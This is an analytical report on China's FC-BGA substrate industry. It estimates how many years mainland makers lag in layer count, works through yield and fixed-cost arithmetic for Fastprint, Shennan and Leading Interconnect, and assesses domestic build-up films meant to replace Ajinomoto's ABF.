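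Finer lines can reduce the number of layers a substrate needs. Suppose pads 60 μm wide sit 100 μm apart, centre to centre, leaving a 40 μm gap. At 9/12 μm, only one line fits through the gap, because one line with its spacing takes up 33 μm and two would need 54 μm. At 8/8 μm, two lines fit, taking up exactly 40 μm. Each layer can bring out the outermost row of contacts, which has a clear path, plus one more row for each line that fits between the pads, so the finer lines raise the number of rows per layer from two to three. A chip with 12 rows of signal contacts would then need four layers for them instead of six. This reduction is not yet available in Leading Interconnect's volume products, because the company has reached 8/8 μm only in samples and two lines that exactly fill the gap leave no margin for error.

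### How many years behind?

The leading makers were supplying 24-layer substrates for Ponte Vecchio, a commercial accelerator, by January 2023. Other products may have used 24 layers earlier, so the lags below are minimums.

| Maker | When it reached 24 layers in volume | Lag behind January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Leading Interconnect | Between 2024 and mid-2026, by its own account | 1 to 3.5 years |
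| Shennan Circuits | Not by May 2026; about early to mid-2027 at its recent pace | About 4 years |
| Fastprint | No large-volume FC-BGA production by mid-2026 | Unknown, at least 3.5 years |

The range for Leading Interconnect is wide because the company does not give a date for its first 24-layer product. Its Shenzhen plant entered mass production in 2024, and the company made the 24-layer claim in July 2026. The estimate for Shennan assumes that adding another two layers takes nine months to a year, as it did between August 2025 and May 2026. Adding layers may take longer at higher layer counts.

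The same comparison shows a smaller gap in size. TSMC planned for 100 × 100 mm substrates in about 2026, and Leading Interconnect claimed to be mass-producing that size by the middle of that year. Its lag could be close to zero, although the leading makers presumably had boards ready for TSMC to test well before then. Leading Interconnect's later board has more than twice the area of Ponte Vecchio's substrate, so it is harder to make in that respect.

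For plants located in mainland China, the lag is between zero and about three and a half years. AT&S, one of the leaders, owns the Chongqing plant and could eliminate the lag for any product it chose to make there. For plants owned by mainland companies, the lag is about four years at best. A Chinese chip designer that lost access to both imported boards and the foreign-owned plants would be limited to what Shennan can make.

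These dates are also not directly comparable, because Ponte Vecchio was a finished product on sale, while the Chinese dates are for production claims that do not name a chip. The most demanding customers can take years to qualify a board, so the first Chinese-made accelerator on a 24-layer board from a mainland-owned plant could come well after 2027.

### Why capability does not show volume

A plant can truthfully claim to mass-produce 24-layer boards even if it fills only one order for them a year. Leading Interconnect's sales figures give some idea of what else it ships. Its average price per panel of FC-BGA boards fell 22%, from RMB 10,089 in 2023 to RMB 7,839 in 2025. This is odd for a company moving into larger boards with more layers, which should cost more.

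Since the company's output figures appear to count build-up rounds, dividing them by panels sold gives a rough number of rounds per panel.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average price per panel, RMB | 10,089 | 7,881 | 7,839 | 7,866 |
| Build-up rounds per panel sold | 9.1 | 6.5 | 5.9 | 5.9 |
| Revenue per round, RMB | 1,105 | 1,207 | 1,330 | 1,327 |
| AI and high-performance computing, share of FC-BGA revenue | 21% | 67% | 74% | 81% |
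| Network chips, share of FC-BGA revenue | 63% | 16% | 17% | 6% |

The last two rows assume that all the company's revenue in these categories comes from FC-BGA boards, the only type it lists for them.

A board with 5.9 rounds on each side of a two-layer core has about 14 layers. The true average is probably lower, because the output figure includes rounds on panels that later failed or went into stock. Cores with more layers would raise the average by about two.

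The figures also set an upper limit on the share of panels that could have held the most advanced boards, though the real share could be far smaller. A 24-layer board with a two-layer core takes 11 rounds. If all the remaining panels sold in 2025 had only six layers, which take two rounds, at most 43% of panels could have held 24-layer boards. If the remaining panels averaged ten layers, the limit drops to 27%.

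The lower price probably reflects a change in product mix. In 2023 most of the company's FC-BGA revenue came from boards for network chips, such as those in switches. These boards can have up to 20 layers and use film grades that weaken signals less. Nine rounds on a two-layer core make 20 layers, so the 2023 average fits a year dominated by such boards. By 2025 most of the revenue came from boards for AI and server processors, some of which have as few as eight layers. Revenue per round rose by 20% over the same two years, which also suggests that the company sold simpler boards rather than cutting prices for the same ones.

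But the company says mass production did not begin until 2024. In 2023 it probably scrapped many panels and used others for trials, which would inflate the number of rounds per panel sold. If the boards it sold that year really had about six rounds, their price per round was far higher than in 2025, and customers have since received a large discount. Some of that fall in price may have come from larger orders, since small early orders often cost more per panel. The published figures cannot separate the two explanations, and both may be partly right.

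The period since 2024 is easier to interpret because nearly all of the price fall had happened by then. From 2024 to early 2026, AI and high-performance computing rose from 67% to 81% of revenue, while the average price barely moved and the number of rounds per panel fell slightly. Both the price and the number of rounds should have risen if 24-layer boards had become a large part of sales. Much of the growth probably came from simpler boards, such as those for ordinary server processors.

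## What yields do Chinese plants reach, and what does lost yield cost?

Fastprint, a mainland-owned maker, puts its FC-BGA yield at more than 95% for boards with few layers and more than 90% for boards with many. Both figures come from samples and small batches. The subsidiary that runs its main FC-BGA plant, in Guangzhou, lost RMB 273 million on revenue of RMB 33 million in the first half of 2026. Failed boards account for very little of that loss. The plant has too few orders, mainly because customers take years to approve a new supplier.

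### How small losses multiply

A plant that gets 98% of its boards through each build-up round seems to be doing well. But a board has to survive every round, so after nine rounds only 0.98⁹ of them, or 83%, are still good. The same sum for other cases, all of them illustrations:

| Yield per round | 5 rounds (12 layers) | 9 rounds (20 layers) | 11 rounds (24 layers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 91% | 90% |
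| 98% | 90% | 83% | 80% |
| 95% | 77% | 63% | 57% |

A maker that wants a 90% yield on a 24-layer board can lose only about 1% of its boards in each build-up round. It can't remove bad boards along the way, so they stay on the panel and use up film, copper and machine time until the end.

Size has a separate effect. Suppose that dust specks and other small defects land at random on the panel, with an average density D. The share of boards of area A that escape them all is then

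Y = exp(−D × A)

If 90% of 830 mm² boards are good, D is about 1.3 defects per 10,000 mm². At that density, only 28% of 10,000 mm² boards are good. The table applies this to the two panels from the Meritz example, again assuming six layers of film for the small board and 18 for the large one.

| | 830 mm² board | 10,000 mm² board |
|---|---|---|
| Boards per panel | 270 | 20 |
| Yield | 90% | 28% |
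| Good boards per panel | 243 | 5.6 |
| Film used per good board | 65 cm² | 8,500 cm² |

Including failed boards, each good large board takes about 130 times as much film as a small one, instead of 40 times. Even that estimate is too low, because the large board has three times as many layers that can have defects. If the defect density applies to each layer separately, the exponent triples and the yield drops to about 2%, or less than one good board from every two panels, which is too few for any plant to stay in business. To get a 90% yield on the large board, a maker has to cut the defect density per layer to a thirty-sixth of the level that was good enough for the small one.

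Real defects often cluster. For instance, a scratch or a bad patch in a plating bath can spoil several neighbouring boards and leave the rest clean. A formula that assumes strong clustering, Y = 1 ÷ (1 + D × A), gives a 43% yield for the large board when fitted to the same 90% for the small one. Warpage and misalignment, by contrast, lower the large board's yield, because they get worse with size. They can also ruin every board on a panel at once. Neither formula accounts for these effects.

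### The yields Fastprint has disclosed

Fastprint gave yield figures at investor meetings in June 2024 and May 2026. 兴森科技's *投资者关系活动记录表* (2024) records the first meeting, with Jiang Wei, the company's board secretary. 兴森科技's *投资者关系活动记录表* (2026) records the second, the annual results meeting, which Jiang attended with the chairman, Qiu Xingya.

| Date | Few layers | Many layers | Stage of production |
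|---|---|---|---|
| 26 June 2024 | Over 90% | About 85% | Small batches in Zhuhai; Guangzhou awaiting product certification |
| 8 May 2026 | Over 95% | Over 90% | Small batches |

Fastprint does not define "many layers", but at both meetings it said it could mass-produce at most 20 layers. If the figures refer to 20-layer boards with a two-layer core, the loss per round fell from about 1.8% to 1.2%, which is real progress for a plant with so little work.

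The figures are much harder to interpret without a board size. In May 2026, Fastprint gave its largest size as 120 × 120 mm but didn't give the yield at that size. If Fastprint reached 90% on boards 50 mm square, the random-defect formula gives 66% for boards 100 mm square and 55% for boards 120 mm square. A fair comparison with Unimicron or Ibiden would need yields for boards of the same size and layer count.

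Yield may also be higher in small batches because engineers can watch a few panels closely and run them on the best machines. But a sample run often involves an unfamiliar design, and yield might improve once the plant makes the same board every day.

Shennan's answers to investors about its FC-BGA boards cover layer counts and customer tests but not yield. 深南电路's *投资者关系活动记录表* (2025), the notes of a May meeting, describes the first phase of the Guangzhou plant as still ramping up about a year and a half after Shennan connected the production line in the last quarter of 2023.

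### What an idle plant costs

Fastprint spent RMB 734 million on its FC-BGA project in 2024, counting labour, depreciation, energy and materials. It spent RMB 330 million in the first half of 2025, according to 兴森科技's *投资者关系活动记录表* (2025), the notes of an August call with investors. Spending was almost exactly the same in the first half of 2026, even though sample orders had grown sharply over that year, so most of the cost must be fixed.

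The Guangzhou subsidiary's revenue is small by comparison. A shareholder at the May 2026 meeting put it at RMB 27 million for 2025, down from RMB 35 million in 2024, and asked why it had fallen. 兴森科技 did not dispute the figures and replied that the project had fallen short of expectations from 2023 to 2025. In the first half of 2026, the subsidiary's revenue was RMB 32.7 million, more than the shareholder's figure for all of 2025.

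Better yield would barely reduce the half-year loss. If the subsidiary's yield were 85%, raising it to 100% would give 18% more boards from the same panels. At the same prices, the extra boards would be worth less than RMB 6 million, and the loss was 47 times that.

Depreciation is probably the largest single cost. 兴森科技 reported that Fastprint had invested more than RMB 3.8 billion in FC-BGA substrates by August 2025. Writing that off evenly over ten years would come to RMB 380 million a year, more than half of the project's annual cost of about RMB 660 million. Actual depreciation may be lower, since buildings last longer than ten years and part of the plant is unfinished.

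Fastprint would have to sell about 84,000 panels a year at Leading Interconnect's average price of RMB 7,839 per panel to bring in RMB 660 million. The Guangzhou subsidiary's revenue in early 2026 was equivalent to about 8,400 panels a year at that price. Even a tenfold increase would not be enough, because film, copper and chemical costs would rise with output.

Two items in Fastprint's accounts suggest that it does not expect a quick recovery. The Guangzhou subsidiary had net assets of RMB 251 million at the end of June, according to 兴森科技, so another loss like the last half-year's would eliminate them unless its owners put in more money. Fastprint has also stopped recording future tax savings from the losses of a semiconductor subsidiary in Zhuhai, where it has its pilot FC-BGA line, because it doesn't expect enough profit to use them.

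Shennan can absorb a slow start more easily because it earns money on other substrates. Its gross margin on all substrates fell 5.7 percentage points to 18.2% in 2024, then to 15.2% in the first half of 2025, 10.3 points lower than a year earlier. On substrate revenue of RMB 1.74 billion in that half, a 10.3-point drop equals about RMB 180 million of gross profit. Shennan blamed part of the fall on the Guangzhou ramp-up and the rest on more expensive materials, such as the gold salts used in plating.

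### A plant with orders

Leading Interconnect offers a rough check from a busier plant.

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | First quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output as a share of installed capacity | 14% | 42% | 69% | 93% |
| Output as a share of capacity if fully equipped | 3.5% | 13% | 22% | 33% |
| Depreciation and amortisation in cost of sales, share of revenue | 35.7% | 28.8% | 23.0% | 19.9% |
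| Gross margin | −42.7% | −5.1% | 3.5% | – |
| Goods returned by customers, share of revenue | 2.0% | 1.3% | 0.8% | 0.2% |

The last three rows cover the whole company, including the simpler substrates it makes in Qinhuangdao.

The company's build-up output per panel sold fell from 9.1 in 2023 to 5.9 in 2025, which could mean that the plant now scraps far fewer panels. The ratio depends on the number of build-up rounds and the share of panels that reach a customer. The figures in the table come from working backwards from the ratio, assuming stocks did not change.

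| If panels averaged | Share sold in 2023 | Share sold in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 rounds (10 layers) | 44% | 68% |
| 5 rounds (12 layers) | 55% | 85% |
| 5.5 rounds (13 layers) | 60% | 93% |

But the average number of rounds probably fell as simpler boards replaced network boards, and trial panels and unfinished stock would have inflated the 2023 ratio.

The ratio could also miss failed boards. If the company counts a panel as sold even when a third of its boards have failed, the loss lowers the price per panel and leaves the ratio unchanged. The ratio is therefore a better measure of ruined panels than of yield in the usual sense. For 2025, it suggests that at least two-thirds of panels reached customers, if they averaged four or more rounds. It shows no further improvement in early 2026.

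Gross margin, another clue to yield, rose by 46 percentage points between 2023 and 2025. Spreading depreciation over more sales accounts for about 13 of those points, so the other 33 came from materials, labour and other costs growing more slowly than revenue. Higher yield would have that effect, but so would better prices or a more profitable mix of products. The fall in returned boards is encouraging, although returns exclude the bad boards that the final test caught.

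For a plant this busy, yield is worth a lot of money. If Leading Interconnect's FC-BGA yield was 80% in 2025 and could have reached 90%, the same panels would have given 12.5% more good boards, worth about RMB 120 million. The whole company's gross profit that year was about RMB 99 million.

### Why approval takes years

Customers are cautious because a board that fails in use can ruin an expensive processor and its memory. Frost & Sullivan puts the usual qualification time for a substrate at about two years, and at two to four years for FC-BGA boards that go under CPUs and GPUs. Qualification moves from sample development and performance tests to small trial batches and then to stable mass production. Customers seldom switch suppliers after completing it.

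Fastprint (兴森科技) was more optimistic in 2024. It estimated that a customer would take about six months to assess the factory and about six more to certify a product, then place small-batch orders followed by volume orders. It said the industry usually needed around 18 months to go from building a plant to mass production. On that basis, it expected the Guangzhou plant to complete product certification in the third quarter of 2024 and then start mass production.

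The FC-BGA project had still not reached mass production in November 2025, according to *兴森科技* (杨 and 王, 2025), a research note for the brokerage Changjiang Securities. Large-volume production had not begun by the end of June 2026, so the project was at least 21 months late.

Fastprint told investors in May 2026 that the timing of volume orders depended mostly on the recovery in demand, its customers' production schedules and how they manage their suppliers. That explanation suits Fastprint, but it is plausible, because the company was claiming a yield of about 85% on boards with many layers two years earlier and the orders did not come. But customers may not have trusted a yield from small batches, and Fastprint said in 2024 that the step up to volume depended on quality, technology and delivery.

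New suppliers therefore face a circular problem, because customers want to see a good, steady yield before they place large orders, and a plant needs large orders to improve its yield. A plant needs that volume partly because small improvements are hard to detect without testing many boards. Suppose engineers adjust a plating bath and want to know whether yield has risen from 85% to 90%. If boards fail independently, the engineers need to test roughly 700 boards before the change and 700 after it to have an 80% chance of telling an improvement from luck. At 20 boards to a panel, that is 35 panels each time. Clustered defects raise the number, and the plant has many other settings to adjust.

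The Guangzhou subsidiary's revenue in early 2026 equalled about 700 panels a month at Leading Interconnect's prices, spread over samples for various customers. Leading Interconnect sold almost 16,000 panels a month. It can run the same experiment in a fraction of the time, and on boards it will keep making.

Fastprint's reported yields improved between 2024 and 2026 without large orders, so a plant can raise its yields by making samples. But progress is slow, and the company pays for a nearly empty factory in the meantime.

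### Has the shortage brought orders?

A shortage gives customers a reason to try new suppliers, so it might break the circle. Frost & Sullivan expects world demand for FC-BGA substrates to rise from 94.7% of supply in 2025 to 104.7% in 2026 and 125.6% in 2030.

Leading Interconnect has benefited. It sold more than twice as many FC-BGA panels in the first quarter of 2026 as a year earlier, and its installed machines were running at nearly full capacity. According to 張 (2025), writing for the Taiwanese financial news site cnyes, its parent, Zhen Ding, said in November 2025 that sample orders for large AI-chip boards had risen sharply and that it expected revenue from these boards to climb steeply in each quarter of 2026. I-Connect007 reported that Zhen Ding's combined revenue from servers, optical modules and substrates rose 113% in the first half of 2026, though that figure does not separate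 out substrates.

As of March, Leading Interconnect's average price per FC-BGA panel was 4% lower than a year earlier. The shortage had therefore brought the company more work but no obvious power to charge more, unless a shift to simpler boards hid a price rise.

Shennan also seems to be doing better, but the reason is less clear. Its substrate plants have been busy since late 2025, and it named growing output in Guangzhou as one reason it expects company profit for the first half of 2026 to rise 54% to 69%. However, Guangzhou makes simpler substrates as well as FC-BGA boards, and Shennan attributes much of the demand to memory chips.

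Fastprint is the cleanest test because it makes both types of substrate under the same management. The memory boom filled its plants for simpler substrates. Fastprint opened an extra line for them in Zhuhai in July 2025, and the Zhuhai business was profitable by the first half of 2026, according to 兴森科技. Revenue from all its substrates rose 67% from a year earlier, but FC-BGA boards were still a small part of it. The company had customers waiting for the simpler boards and could turn new machines into sales within a year, while for FC-BGA boards it received more requests for samples.

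Those requests could still lead to volume orders. Fastprint received more sample orders in the first half of 2025 than in all of 2024, and they rose sharply again in the first half of 2026. If customers began serious testing in 2025, volume orders would follow between 2027 and 2029, based on Frost & Sullivan's figure of two to four years, and boards should still be scarce then. But when shareholders asked in May 2026 about orders from Nvidia and AMD, Fastprint replied only that it was working to win overseas customers.

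Fastprint will also have more competition by then. Leading Interconnect plans to finish equipping its first Shenzhen plant in the last quarter of 2026 and to open a second, with the same designed capacity, in the first quarter of 2027. It already has approved products, and its customers can move orders to the new lines, although they may want to check those lines first. Fastprint warns in its half-year report that slow certification could leave its new substrate lines underused, with high depreciation per board.

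## What must a substitute film do, and which Chinese films come close?

On public evidence, the Chinese film closest to replacing ABF is CBF, made by Zhejiang Huazheng New Materials in Hangzhou. Chinese substrate makers were testing it by mid-2025. According to a summary of broker research from August 2026, Huazheng and a second company, Hongchang Electronic Materials, were at the stage of validation and small-batch delivery. Huazheng has reported no further progress in its own filings. The tests are hard to pass because a build-up film needs several properties at once, and improving one tends to worsen another.

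### What the film is made of

A build-up film is made mainly of epoxy resin, a hardener and tiny spheres of silica glass. When a substrate plant bakes the film, the hardener opens reactive rings on the epoxy molecules and links the molecules into a rigid network. The film maker lets this reaction run only partway, so the film can still melt in the plant's laminator. The film has to stay cold in storage because the reaction slowly continues.

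The hardener affects how much signal energy is lost in the film. Phenolic hardeners, a common type, leave hydroxyl groups in the cured resin. Each group has a slightly positive end and a slightly negative end, so a signal's changing electric field twists it back and forth, and the signal loses some of its energy as heat. Active-ester hardeners leave far fewer of these groups.

Film makers add silica mainly to reduce expansion. They use round particles because crushed grains catch on each other when the resin flows. The particles are typically less than a micrometre across, small enough to enter a 12 μm gap between copper lines.

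To make the film, a company mixes the ingredients with solvent into a varnish, spreads the varnish on the polyester carrier and dries it. The film copies the carrier's surface, so a scratch in the carrier becomes a ridge in the film. Thickness errors can also add up. If a film is 1 μm too thick along one edge and the plant laminates nine layers the same way round, that edge ends up 9 μm too high.

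### The properties that have to hold together

When the temperature rises by 100°C, a 100 mm length of copper grows by 0.17 mm and the same length of silicon by about 0.03 mm. An older ABF grade, GX-13, would grow by 0.46 mm if nothing held it back. Ajinomoto's datasheets give approximately these values for four grades:

| Grade | Expansion, ppm per °C | Glass transition, °C | Dielectric constant | Dielectric loss | Stiffness, GPa |
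|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GX-13 | 46 | 156 | 3.1 | 0.019 | 4.0 |
| GX-92 | 39 | 153 | 3.2 | 0.017 | 5.0 |
| GX-T31 | 23 | 154 | 3.4 | 0.014 | 7.5 |
| GZ-41 | 20 | 176 | 3.3 | 0.0074 | 9.0 |

Above its glass transition temperature, a film's hardened network softens and expands about three times as much per degree. Soldering heats a board to around 250°C, above the transition temperature of all four grades, so a film with a lower transition temperature spends more of each soldering cycle expanding at the higher rate.

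The silica that lowers a film's expansion also makes it stiffer, which offsets some of the benefit of the lower expansion shown in the table. The stress between two bonded materials depends roughly on stiffness multiplied by the difference in expansion. Against copper, which expands by 17 ppm per °C, that product is 4.0 × 29 = 116 for GX-13 and 9.0 × 3 = 27 for GZ-41. Against silicon, at about 3 ppm, it is 172 and 153. The newer film therefore puts much less stress on the copper lines and vias, but its mismatch with the chip causes almost as much stress as before.

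The dielectric constant determines signal speed and, together with the shape of the wiring, the impedance of each line. Designers choose line widths to suit a particular film, so a substitute with a constant of 3.6 instead of 3.3 would lower the impedance by about 4%, which might be enough to require a new design. A Chinese film therefore has to match the constant of the ABF grade it replaces, as even a lower one could raise the impedance too far.

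Dielectric loss is the share of signal energy that the film turns into heat, and it matters more at high frequencies. For a line surrounded by film, the loss is approximately

loss in dB per cm = 0.91 × frequency in GHz × √(dielectric constant) × dielectric loss

In an April 2026 report on Huazheng, the brokerage Shenwan Hongyuan calculates that a 112 Gb/s link needs a frequency of about 28 GHz, because each pulse carries two bits. The same method gives 56 GHz for a 224 Gb/s link. At 56 GHz, about 17% of the signal's power would remain after 5 cm of wiring with GX-92, and 45% with GZ-41. These estimates ignore losses in the copper and assume that each film's datasheet loss, which Ajinomoto measures at a much lower frequency, is the same at 56 GHz.

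The copper also has to stick to the film, which it does by anchoring in the pits that desmear leaves. Deep pits hold it strongly but trap seed copper, and the final etch eats into fine lines as it removes that copper. Deep pits also slow fast signals, because at 56 GHz the current runs in roughly the outer 0.3 μm of the copper and has to follow every bump. The best films hold copper on a nearly smooth surface, partly through chemical bonds.

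### What more silica costs

Adding silica is the obvious way to reduce expansion. Suppose that the hardened resin expands by 70 ppm per °C and silica by 0.5. If expansion follows the share of each by volume, a film with a silica share s expands by

70 × (1 − s) + 0.5 × s

Silica also thickens the melted film. A standard formula for suspensions, with a mix of ball sizes that would jam solid at 80% silica, makes the melt thicker than plain resin by a factor of

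1 ÷ (1 − s ÷ 0.8)²

| Silica, share of volume | Expansion, ppm per °C | Viscosity, relative to plain resin |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70 | 1 |
| 35% | 46 | 3 |
| 50% | 35 | 7 |
| 65% | 25 | 28 |
| 70% | 21 | 64 |

These figures are illustrative, but the expansion values cover much the same range as those of the ABF grades. Raising the silica content from 35% to 65% almost halves the expansion and makes the melt nine times as viscous. Going from 65% to 70% reduces expansion by only 3 or 4 ppm and more than doubles the viscosity.

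A thick melt is a problem because the film must fill every gap between the copper lines before it hardens. At the same pressure, a gap that takes 5 seconds to fill with the 35% film takes 45 seconds with the 65% film. The plant can raise the temperature to thin the resin, but heat also speeds up hardening. The film maker can use smaller resin molecules, but these may leave the film sticky before baking or brittle afterwards.

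A better solution is to blend balls of different sizes, so that small ones fit between large ones. Balls of a single size jam at about 64% of the volume, so a 65% film made from them would not flow. But small balls have a lot of surface for the resin to wet. At 65% silica, balls 0.5 μm across have 7.8 m² of surface per cubic centimetre of film. Film makers treat the silica with a coupling agent, a chemical that bonds to both glass and resin. Where the treatment fails, moisture can creep in along the balls.

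Adding silica also weakens the film's adhesion to copper. A film with 65% silica has about half as much resin at its surface as one with 35% silica, and permanganate etches only the resin. Etching too little leaves the copper nothing to grip, while etching too much loosens silica balls, which then come away with the copper. With more silica in the film, the laser also leaves more of it behind in each via, and the stiffer film cracks more easily at the corners of copper pads.

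A rival can measure how much silica ABF contains by burning off the resin and weighing what remains. It is much harder to work out the silica's surface treatment, the mix of particle sizes and the drying conditions, so a copy with the right ingredients can still fail on the production line.

### What Sekisui had to prove

Japan's Sekisui Chemical shows that a second supplier can enter the market. It sells build-up films for FC-BGA substrates, and large substrate makers in Japan and Taiwan have adopted them, according to QYResearch's market study *ABF (Ajinomoto Build-up Film)*. Sekisui says its films work on existing semi-additive lines, so a plant does not need new machines. It also says contract packaging companies have mounted chips on boards that contain the films. It is developing lower-loss films for 224 Gb/s network switches.

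A Chinese film needs the same evidence, and may win very little business even with it. QYResearch puts Ajinomoto's share of the world build-up film market at 96.42% and Japan's share of production at 98.66%. If Ajinomoto makes all its film in Japan, the other Japanese suppliers, including Sekisui and Taiyo Ink, share the 2.24% between those figures. That is less than US$12 million a year in a world market of US$514 million.

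Customers have had little reason to switch because film is a small part of a substrate's price. QYResearch puts mainland China at 13.91% of world film consumption, or about RMB 510 million a year. That is roughly 7% of the RMB 7.7 billion that Frost & Sullivan estimates for FC-BGA substrates in the mainland. A film that cost 20% less would save a substrate maker about 1.3% of revenue, and a yield drop of just over one percentage point would cancel that saving. Ajinomoto's 30% price rise increases the incentive to switch, but Chinese customers probably value a secure supply more than a lower price.

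### Huazheng's CBF

Huazheng mainly makes copper-clad laminate, the sheet material used to make circuit boards, and had about 2.8% of the world laminate market in 2024. According to Shenwan Hongyuan, it began developing Creative Build-up Film (CBF) in 2022 with a Shenzhen research institute for advanced electronic materials. The partners set up a joint company that July. Huazheng now lists the joint company as wholly owned, so the institute seems to have given up its stake.

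In its half-year report for 2025, as summarised by Shenwan Hongyuan, Huazheng described a series of CBF products for computing chips and said the main Chinese substrate makers had begun validating the film. The brokerage says Huazheng's Hangzhou plant was able to deliver batch orders by April 2026, which does not establish that it had delivered any. Although Shenwan Hongyuan recommends buying the shares, it lists large-volume delivery of CBF among the events that could raise their price, so large deliveries had probably not yet begun.

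The most recent detailed account from Huazheng (华正新材) is its July prospectus for a share sale, *2026 年度向特定对象发行 A 股股票募集说明书* (2026). Huazheng describes CBF as a recent research focus, suited to CPUs, GPUs, power-management chips and the voice-coil motors that focus phone cameras. It praises the film's dielectric properties, expansion, peel strength, insulation and ease of processing but gives no number for any of them. The prospectus also gives no capacity, customers or sales for CBF.

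Huazheng's sales of CBF film were probably small in 2025. 华正新材's *2025年年度报告摘要* (2026), the summary of its annual report, gives output for laminates, heat-conducting materials and two kinds of composite but not for CBF. According to Shenwan Hongyuan's breakdown, laminates, heat-conducting materials and composites brought in 96.4% of the year's RMB 4.37 billion revenue. That leaves about RMB 157 million, of which RMB 104 million came from outside the main business. The other RMB 53 million or so would have to include sales of CBF, battery-pouch film and anything else the company makes. CBF sales could exceed that amount if Huazheng counts them under laminates.

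Huazheng's spending plans also suggest that it doesn't expect large film orders soon. It wants to raise up to RMB 1.2 billion, of which RMB 1 billion would go to a laminate plant in Zhuhai and the rest to working capital. If it expected large film orders, it would probably have asked for money to fill them. However, Huazheng already has a film line and may not need another until customers approve the product.

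Huazheng's disclosures support the claim of "validation" in the broker research in 中财网's *AI载板国产突破在即* (2026). The small-batch deliveries that the research also reports are plausible, since the plant was ready for them in April, but the July prospectus does not mention any.

### Hongchang's GBF

Hongchang, based in Guangzhou, makes epoxy resin as well as laminates, so it already produces one of the film's ingredients. Its film has Taiwanese origins. 宏昌电子's *2025 年年度报告* (2026) reports that in June 2023 the board approved two agreements between Hongchang's Zhuhai subsidiary and Taiwan's WaferChem Technology, a framework for cooperation in research and sales and a contract for commissioned development. Hongchang calls the film GBF and intends it for FC-BGA substrates and the smaller flip-chip boards used in phones.

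QYResearch counts WaferChem among the world's four main makers of build-up film, so partnering with it meant Hongchang did not have to start from nothing. But the partnership leaves Hongchang dependent on know-how from Taiwan, whose government could try to stop further transfers. That dependence would matter less if Hongchang has learned to make the film alone.

Hongchang's stage is less certain than Huazheng's. Hongchang's annual report, published in April 2026, presents GBF under the heading of development. QYResearch, with 2025 as its base year, lists Hongchang's Zhuhai subsidiary as a potential entrant and Huazheng as an existing maker. Hongchang may have started small deliveries since then. But it's also possible that only one of the two companies has, because 中财网 names both companies and both stages in one sentence without specifying which company is at which stage.

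Money could be a constraint for Hongchang, which earned RMB 35 million on revenue of RMB 3.08 billion in 2025, a margin of just over 1%. That leaves little to pay for years of samples, although profit was low partly because the company had just built new resin and laminate plants.

### Shengyi and the others

Shengyi Technology is the candidate with the most resources. It leads China's laminate industry and had revenue of RMB 28.4 billion in 2025, 6.5 times Huazheng's. Shenwan Hongyuan lists it among companies that are either trying to enter the film market or already making small amounts. It is unclear whether Shengyi is making film yet, what grade its film is, and who the customers are. These details are also unclear for several smaller companies.

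| Maker | Film | Origin | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huazheng | CBF | Joint development with a Shenzhen institute from 2022 | Validation at substrate makers by mid-2025; able to deliver batches by April 2026; small batches by August 2026, according to brokers |
| Hongchang | GBF | Agreements with Taiwan's WaferChem, June 2023 | In development in April 2026; validation or small batches by August 2026, according to brokers |
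| Shengyi | – | – | Entering the market or making small amounts, April 2026 |
| Wuhan Sanxuan, EPS, Newfield | – | – | Entering the market or making small amounts, April 2026 |
| Tianhe Defense | – | – | Potential entrant in QYResearch's list; entering or making small amounts in Shenwan Hongyuan's |
| Lotus Holdings, Hinnotech | – | – | Potential entrants, according to QYResearch |

The only evidence for the companies below Hongchang in the table is that they appear on a list, which does not show that they have a film a substrate maker would buy. The list's length may reflect how attractive the market looks more than how many companies have such a film. Several of them could drop out before finishing a qualification.

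### Why simpler chips come first

The maker of a new film can sell it for less demanding products while improving it. Power-management chips and camera motors run at much lower frequencies than AI processors, so they can tolerate a film with higher signal loss. Their boards are also small and have few layers, which makes warpage and misalignment less likely.

They are also far less likely to be ruined by flaws in the film. The 10,000 mm² board from the earlier example contains 36 times as much film as the 830 mm² one, so random flaws that ruin 1% of the small boards would ruin about 30% of the large ones. A film that is good enough for camera motors can therefore still have too many flaws for accelerators.

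QYResearch divides the market into films with a dielectric loss above 0.01 and films with a lower loss. The first group would include the three GX grades of ABF, and the second would include GZ-41. A Chinese film that succeeded only in the first group would still be useful, because it would free scarce ABF for more demanding uses. But that works only if Ajinomoto sells the better grades to Chinese customers, and lower demand for one grade does not always free capacity for another if the two are made on different coating lines.

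### How long qualification takes

The substrate maker has to test how a new film laminates, drills, roughens and plates. It then builds complete boards, a packaging company mounts chips on them, and the chip designer tests the result. A typical endurance test lasts 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, but approval takes years because of the time spent fixing problems, repeating the tests with new batches of film and waiting for a customer to choose a product to try the film on.

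Huazheng's laminates give some idea of how long a new material takes to go from validation to orders. Its low-expansion laminate for large computing chips entered validation with major Chinese customers in 2023 and won small orders in 2025, according to Shenwan Hongyuan. A related grade went from small-batch sales in 2024 to larger batches in the first half of 2025. At that speed, a film in validation by mid-2025 would win small orders by mid-2027 and larger ones in 2028. Small-batch deliveries of CBF in August 2026 would be about a year ahead of that schedule. This could be because validation began well before mid-2025, or because the first orders were for simple chips.

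Boards for AI processors would probably take longer. Frost & Sullivan estimates two to four years for a CPU or GPU substrate. That estimate is for the board, but a new film changes the board enough that a cautious customer would test it again. Counting from mid-2025, the process would end between mid-2027 and mid-2029. The reported cut in ABF supplies to China could shorten the process by making customers accept more risk.

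Film makers also have few good production lines to practise on. Parent companies influence which materials the big foreign-owned plants use. Fastprint and Shennan have more reason to help a Chinese film maker, but revenue at Fastprint's main plant is equivalent to only about 700 panels a month at Leading Interconnect's prices. If each panel took the 4.8 m² of film that a 9-2-9 board needs, the plant would use 3,400 m² a month. A coating line half a metre wide, running at an assumed 10 metres a minute, would make that much in about 11 hours.

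### Patents, resin and silica

Shenwan Hongyuan attributes Ajinomoto's dominance to the technology and patents it has built up since the 1990s, and to early approval by Intel and other large customers. Patents generally last 20 years from filing, so any that covered the first ABF, launched in 1999, should have expired by about 2019. Later patents may still protect newer low-loss grades. A Chinese company can probably copy an old grade legally, but boards for AI chips need the newer ones.

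Expired patents may not be enough either. Japan's Mitsubishi Gas Chemical invented BT resin, which makers use in the cores of many substrates. The patents have expired and other companies now make the resin, but their versions are lower in quality, according to Shenwan Hongyuan, and three Japanese companies still hold more than 90% of the market.

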